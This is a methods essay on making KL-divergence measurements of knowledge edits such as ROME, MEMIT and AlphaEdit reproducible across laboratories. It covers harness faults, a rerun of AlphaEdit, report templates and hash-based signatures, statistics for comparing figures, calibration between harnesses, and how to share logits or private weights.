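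### Four checks

| Check | What the second laboratory needs | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from saved logits | Both models' logits, the formula and the averaging method | Errors in the calculation |
| Re-measure with the same harness | Both models, the harness and the test text | Wrong files, unreported settings, effects of hardware |
| Re-measure with another harness | Both models and an exact description of the measurement | Faults in the first harness |
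| Rebuild the edit | The reference model and the full recipe for the edit | Missing steps in the recipe, variation between runs |

Recomputing the figure from saved logits is the check that takes the least computation, because it does not require running either model. It would reveal a reversed direction, a figure in bits or an average divided by the vocabulary size. With the logits from the 2023 tests of ROME and MEMIT, anyone could check whether the published figures are about 50,000 times too small. But if the harness loaded the wrong weights or used the wrong template, the recomputed figure will match the published one even though both are misleading.

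Running the released models through the same harness also tests whether the logits came from those models. A mismatch could mean that the first laboratory uploaded the wrong file or left out a setting. A match shows that the published settings are enough to reproduce the figure, but it doesn't rule out faults in the harness, because both laboratories ran the same code.

Such faults can spread when researchers share code. *ThinkEval* (2025), which studies how knowledge edits affect related facts, takes its implementation and settings for every editing method from the AlphaEdit repository. This helps make the comparison between methods fair, and the study releases its own model versions and configurations. But an error in a shared implementation would affect every study that used it, and agreement between those studies would not reveal the error.

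A harness with separately written code can expose this kind of error. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes a comparison in which three implementations of the knowledge test MMLU gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, though it does not show which harness is wrong.

Researchers can also compare two implementations of the edit itself. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit did not work on Llama 2 or Mistral in the toolkit EasyEdit, and that AlphaEdit's original code gave consistent results. A fault in EasyEdit's version is therefore a less likely explanation, unless the original code has the same fault.

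Rebuilding the edit tests whether the description is complete. The new edited model will rarely be identical to the original, because random seeds and software versions can differ. The second laboratory therefore also needs to know how much the KL divergence varies between repeated runs. Missing details are common in other fields too. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) used AI agents to reproduce numerical results from 13 astrophysics papers in *Nature*. In 11 of them, the description had at least one problem that kept it from specifying a unique route to the result.

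If a rebuilt edit gives a different KL divergence, the other checks can help locate the cause. For example, if the second laboratory gets the published figure from the released models but not from its rebuilt edit, the difference probably comes from the edit rather than the measurement.

### A rerun of AlphaEdit

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated AlphaEdit's edits with the original code and settings, except for changes needed to resolve software dependencies. It used the original paper's three models: Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It inserted 2,000 facts from CounterFact into each model in batches of 100, then did the same with ZsRE on fresh copies.

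The measures based on probabilities were close to the published values. On CounterFact, the success rate, the success rate on reworded prompts and the score for neighbouring facts were all within about 1 percentage point. On ZsRE, they were within about 2 points.

Two measures based on text that the edited model writes did not hold up. Fluency uses the entropy of that text to measure how varied it is, and consistency measures whether the text fits the edited fact. The table gives the CounterFact results.

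| Model | Fluency: published | Fluency: rerun | Fluency: unedited | Consistency: published | Consistency: rerun | Consistency: unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 622 | 569 | 569 | 32.40 | 3.44 | 3.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 598 | 547 | 526 | 39.38 | 2.57 | 2.89 |
| GPT-J | 619 | 522 | 515 | 42.08 | 15.44 | 14.90 |

Consistency scores in the rerun were between 2.7 and 15 times lower than published. The unedited models scored about as low, so damage from the edit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the function that generates the text. It sets the context length to that of the shortest prompt in each batch, which may misalign the stored context for longer prompts. When they used Hugging Face's function instead and processed one prompt at a time, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still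 scored low and wrote incoherent text. The remaining gap could come from another fault in the code or from the edit, and they did not determine which.

The original code did not record the unedited model's scores during the editing run, so Suresh and Hariharan wrote a separate script to record them. Without those scores, readers could easily have attributed the entire drop to the edit.

Measuring the noise floor by comparing the unedited model with itself would probably not have exposed this fault. Both runs would receive the same misaligned context, so the KL divergence would be close to zero. A laboratory that measures KL divergence on generated replies should therefore also read some of them.

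Suresh and Hariharan then tried AlphaEdit on five newer models. On Gemma 2 2B, it initially scored near zero on both CounterFact and ZsRE. The tokenizer adds a start-of-text token to every string, including the answers, so the harness looked up the probability of that token instead of the answer's first word. After they corrected this, the success rate was still only 45 per cent on CounterFact and 0.4 per cent on ZsRE. The harness fault had hidden a separate problem with the edit, which they attribute to a normalization step in Gemma's layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the success rates were 99.8 and 96.8 per cent respectively.

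Suresh and Hariharan also tested up to 10,000 edits, while the original paper stopped at 3,000. On CounterFact, the success rate after 5,000 edits was 48 to 49 per cent for all four models they tested, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. For GPT-J, the rate was back at 98 per cent after 10,000 edits. They could not say whether this recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

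The study reports no KL divergences, so it neither confirms nor refutes any KL figure for AlphaEdit. It also remade the edits, so it could not fully separate faults in the evaluation from damage to the models. Running the original team's edited models through an independent harness would test the low consistency scores more directly.

### A complete report

The table shows what a laboratory could publish with one KL figure, using an invented MEMIT edit as the example. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The table gives only the first four characters of each hash, but a real report should give the full hash.

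| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 16-bit weights, hash 3f9a |
| Edited model | Saved weights, hash b07d |
| Edit settings | MEMIT; output matrix of the MLP in layers 4 to 8, counting from zero; λ = 15,000; 400 facts inserted together; settings file attached |
| Seed | 7 |
| Success rate | 376 of 400 facts (94%); the model writes its own answer and another model judges the meaning |
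| Test text | 400 prompts about neighbouring facts, one per edited fact; none used to choose settings; hash c2e1 |
| Token IDs | File with the exact input sequence for every prompt, hash 8d40 |
| Rendered template | Llama 3 chat template; no system prompt or date; one start-of-text token; full text attached |
| Measured positions | Last input token, which predicts the first token of the reply; 400 positions |
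| Formula | KL from reference to edited model, in nats; all 128,256 vocabulary entries; no minimum probability |
| Averaging | Mean over prompts |
| Precision | Models and saved logits in FP16; KL calculation in FP32 |
| Software | Harness klcheck 1.4.0, PyTorch 2.8.0, CUDA 12.8; code attached |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory; batch size 1 |
| Noise floor | 0.00002 nats, from the unedited model with different kernels |
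| Result | Mean 0.100 nats, median 0.034, maximum 1.9 |
| Standard error and interval | 0.008; 95% interval from 0.084 to 0.116, for this edited model only |
| Variation between edits | Not measured; one run |
| Per-position values | File with 400 KL values and their prompt numbers |

Token IDs are the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary. The rendered template shows the same input as readable text.

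A hash identifies a file rather than a model, so saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. The report should therefore also name the format. If two files have different hashes, a laboratory can load both and check whether the weights are the same.

For steering, a laboratory should publish the vector, its coefficient, the layer and the tokens at which the harness adds it. For quantization, it should publish the quantized file and, if it used an importance matrix, the matrix and the text used to compute it. For a sweep over edit strengths, it should publish the KL divergence and success rate at each setting, so that readers can compare methods at equal success rates.

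The interval should account for any groups of related items in the test text. If the example had four prompts per edited fact, the report should give the number of prompts and the number of facts. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

Even a detailed list can omit a step that its writers took for granted, so *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* recommends publishing the exact evaluation code and the full prompts. It also advises against describing a method only by citing an earlier paper, because that paper may lack the details too.

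The software version matters even for simple statistics. llama.cpp's measuring tool used to print the 99th percentile of the KL divergence twice. In the llama.cpp documentation, the comparison of BF16 with FP16 has two identical lines giving the 99th percentile as 0.000222 nats. The code change *fix KLD percentile output* replaced the duplicate with the 90th percentile, "as originally intended (presumably)".

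Suppose a laboratory's script reads the 90th percentile from its usual place in the output. The script would record 0.000222 with the old version, but with the corrected version it would record a value between the median of 0.000013 and the 99th percentile of 0.000222. The recorded figure could fall by a factor of up to 17 even though the models and logits had not changed. The documentation gives the program revision, processor and GPU for each set of KL results, which helps readers trace such differences.

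### A short signature

Few readers will check every row of a long table. Machine translation researchers had a similar problem with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. The score depends on how software splits and cleans the text before counting, but papers often omitted these details.

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured the effect by scoring one translation system's output after several common kinds of processing. Across 12 language directions, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and by about 1 point on average. For German to English, the scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Differences of this size are often larger than the improvements claimed for new methods.

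Other choices could affect scores even more. Scoring against two human translations instead of one raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. One standard English–German test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not say which they had used. Post examined seven influential papers and found the processing unclear in four.

Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that downloads standard test sets and processes the human translations itself, so that users cannot alter them by mistake. It also prints a signature to include in a paper. Post's example begins:

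`BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1`

These fields record that upper and lower case count as different, that the translation is from English to German, and that each sentence has one human translation. The rest of the signature gives the smoothing method, test set, tokenizer and program version.

A KL harness could print something similar. For the example above, the signature might be:

`KL+dir.ref-edit+unit.nat+ref.3f9a+edit.b07d+text.c2e1+ids.8d40+pos.last+vocab.full+mean.prompt+calc.fp32+v.klcheck-1.4.0`

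If two laboratories compare different edits of the same model, only the "edit" field in their signatures should differ. A different "ids" field would mean that the models received different input, even if both laboratories named the same test text. Across model families, the "ref" and "ids" fields will always differ, so readers could also tell from the signatures that they shouldn't compare the figures directly.

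The signature cannot replace the full report. It leaves out the hardware, the success rate and the edit settings, and it doesn't show that the code correctly applied the settings it does record. Four characters of a hash are enough to spot most mismatches but not to identify a file securely. The version field helps if someone later finds a fault like the duplicated percentile.

Laboratories also have to report signatures routinely. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. In the last two years of that period, nearly 40 per cent compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. sacreBLEU was becoming more popular but was still far from widely used, even among papers that copied scores. The study also showed that copied scores can hide differences in processing. Changing the processing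 alone raised the score of one Japanese–English system from 25.5 to 27.8.

### When two laboratories get different figures

Suppose laboratory A publishes the figure from the example above, a mean KL divergence of 0.100 nats with a standard error of 0.008. Laboratory B measures the same two models and gets 0.112 nats, with a standard error of 0.009. Whether the gap of 0.012 nats matters depends on which prompts the laboratories used.

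If each laboratory drew its own prompts at random from the same source, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.008² + 0.009²) = 0.012

The gap is about one standard error, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.012 to 0.036 nats. Different prompts could easily produce a gap this size, so the results agree. But this is only weak evidence that the procedures match, because a difference in procedure that added 0.03 nats would also fall within the interval.

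If both laboratories used the same 400 prompts, the choice of prompts can't explain the gap between their mean KL divergences, because an unusually sensitive prompt would raise both means by the same amount. If the models are also identical, the laboratories should get the same KL divergence for every prompt, apart from rounding.

Rounding is too small to explain the difference between the two figures. If both laboratories have a noise floor of 0.00002 nats, the square rule for small changes puts B's figure at roughly 0.106 at most, even if rounding lowered A's figure and raised B's as much as possible. The laboratories must therefore have done something differently, although their published intervals overlap.

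The per-prompt values can help them to find the cause.

| Pattern in the two sets of values | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every value differs by the same factor | Different units, or division by a number such as the vocabulary size |
| The values match but the means differ | Different averaging, or prompts missing from one mean |
| Most values match but a few differ greatly | Shortened prompts, a list of top tokens or a minimum probability |
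| Nearly all values differ, by varying factors | A different template, position or direction |
| Tiny differences both ways | Rounding |

If 396 of the 400 prompts matched and B's values were 1.2 nats higher on the other four, those four would account for the whole gap of 0.012 nats. The laboratories could then examine four prompts instead of reading each other's code.

If nearly all the values differed, A and B could compare signatures. The "ids" field might differ because B's harness added a second start-of-text token. B should then repeat the measurement with A's token IDs. A result of 0.100 would confirm the cause, while a result still near 0.112 would suggest another difference. If the signatures match, the cause must be a setting that the signature omits or a fault in one of the harnesses.

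The analysis changes if B used the same prompts but rebuilt the edit. The gap could then come from the edit as well as the measurement. The standard error of the difference depends on r, the correlation between the two laboratories' values across prompts. Miller gives the formula, which here is

√(0.008² + 0.009² − 2 × r × 0.008 × 0.009)

| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gap |
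|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | −0.012 to 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | −0.005 to 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.020 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the gap would probably persist on other prompts of the same kind. Miller recommends publishing the correlation whenever a report compares models, so that readers can calculate the paired error without the individual values. Even a persistent gap would not show whether B followed the recipe incorrectly, because two correct runs with different seeds might also differ by 0.012. Each laboratory would need to do several runs to find out.

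The same approach works for more than two sets of results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to compare several models on the same questions. With two models, this test is equivalent to the paired test. If several laboratories each rebuilt the same edit, they could use it to test whether their mean KL divergences differed by more than the choice of prompts would explain.

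### Calibrating on a shared edit

Before they publish, two laboratories can check their harnesses against each other by measuring the same public edit. They need the same reference model, edited model and token IDs, and at least one set of per-position KL values to compare with. If the values match, the laboratories can be more confident in later comparisons. If not, they can look for the cause on models that both can inspect.

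A single conversion factor between two harnesses works only if the ratio between their figures is the same for every edit. For example, if harness A reports 0.100 and harness B reports 0.144 only because A uses nats and B uses bits, dividing B's later figures by 1.44 makes them comparable with A's. Most other differences between harnesses do not give a constant ratio.

Suppose A measures KL divergence from the reference model to the edited one and B measures it in the opposite direction. In the earlier two-token example, A's figure would be about 1.1 times B's for the weakest edit and 6.6 times B's for the strongest. Multiplying B's figure for the strongest edit by the factor from the weakest would give only about one sixth of A's figure.

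The factor can also depend on the editing method. In tests on GPT-J by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, placing the edited statement before each prompt multiplied the KL divergence by 1.6 for fine-tuning and by 11 for MEMIT. If two laboratories differed only in whether they added the statement, calibrating on a fine-tuned model would give them a factor of 1.6. Multiplying a MEMIT figure measured without the statement by 1.6 would give less than a sixth of the figure measured with it.

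A shared set should contain the unedited model and several edits, such as a weak one, a strong one and a narrow knowledge edit. If the ratio between two harnesses' figures is constant across the edits, that suggests a difference in units or scaling. If the ratio varies, no single factor can convert the figures. In either case, correcting the difference in the harnesses is better than converting their results.

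### The cost of storing logits

One objection is that all this takes too much storage. In the llama.cpp examples, the reference logits for WikiText-2 take 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3. To recompute the figure without running either model, another laboratory also needs the edited model's logits, which bring the total for Llama 3 to about 74 GiB.

These files are large because the test text is long. At two bytes per value, one position takes about 0.26 megabytes for Llama 3, so the 37 GiB file covers roughly 155,000 positions. Many tests of knowledge edits need far fewer positions.

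| Test on Llama 3 | Positions | Logits for both models, 16-bit | Logits for both models, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, last token only | 400 | 0.2 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 400 replies of 100 tokens | 40,000 | 21 GB | 41 GB |

The per-position KL values take up much less space. At four bytes each, 155,000 values take about 0.6 megabytes, so storage is hardly a reason to leave them out. A second laboratory can use them to recalculate the mean, percentiles and interval, and to find the positions where its own values differ. It cannot use them to find a mistake in the formula, because they are the formula's output.

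If the test text is long, the first laboratory can share the logits for a random sample of documents. To make selective reporting harder, it can first publish a hash of each document's logits and then let the second laboratory choose the sample. If 5 per cent of the documents contain errors, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

When both models are public, the publishing laboratory does not need to keep the logits, since anyone with suitable hardware can regenerate them. The hashes, token IDs and per-position values are enough for a useful check. For a small edit, a few saved logits still help, because another laboratory can use them to tell whether a mismatch comes from running the model or from the KL calculation.

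### Weights that a laboratory cannot release

A laboratory may be unable to publish an edited model for legal, commercial or safety reasons. If the reference model is public and only its licence or size prevents publication, the laboratory may be able to release just the change. A ROME edit adds the product of two vectors to one matrix, so another laboratory can recreate it from those vectors and the matrix's location. It can recreate a steering edit from the steering vector and the edit's settings.

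If the change has to stay private, the laboratory can offer access to the model. The reproducibility guidelines reprinted in *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, accept a hosted model as one way for others to reproduce a result. To allow a check of KL divergence, the service has to accept exact token IDs and return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* notes that many commercial services do not return log-probabilities. A service that returned them for only the most likely tokens would allow an approximate check, since leaving out the other tokens introduces errors.

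The second laboratory can also send its harness and a new set of prompts to the first laboratory, which runs them on its own computers and returns the per-position values or the logits. This tests the KL figure on text that the first laboratory did not choose, but the second laboratory has to trust that the first ran the right model. An independent auditor with access to the weights could check their hashes and supervise the run.

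The laboratory can also apply the same recipe to a public model and publish everything about that edit, so that others can test the harness and the instructions. This does not verify the private model's KL divergence, which could be very different. REVS, run with the same settings, produced very different KL divergences on OLMo-7B and Llama 2 7B.
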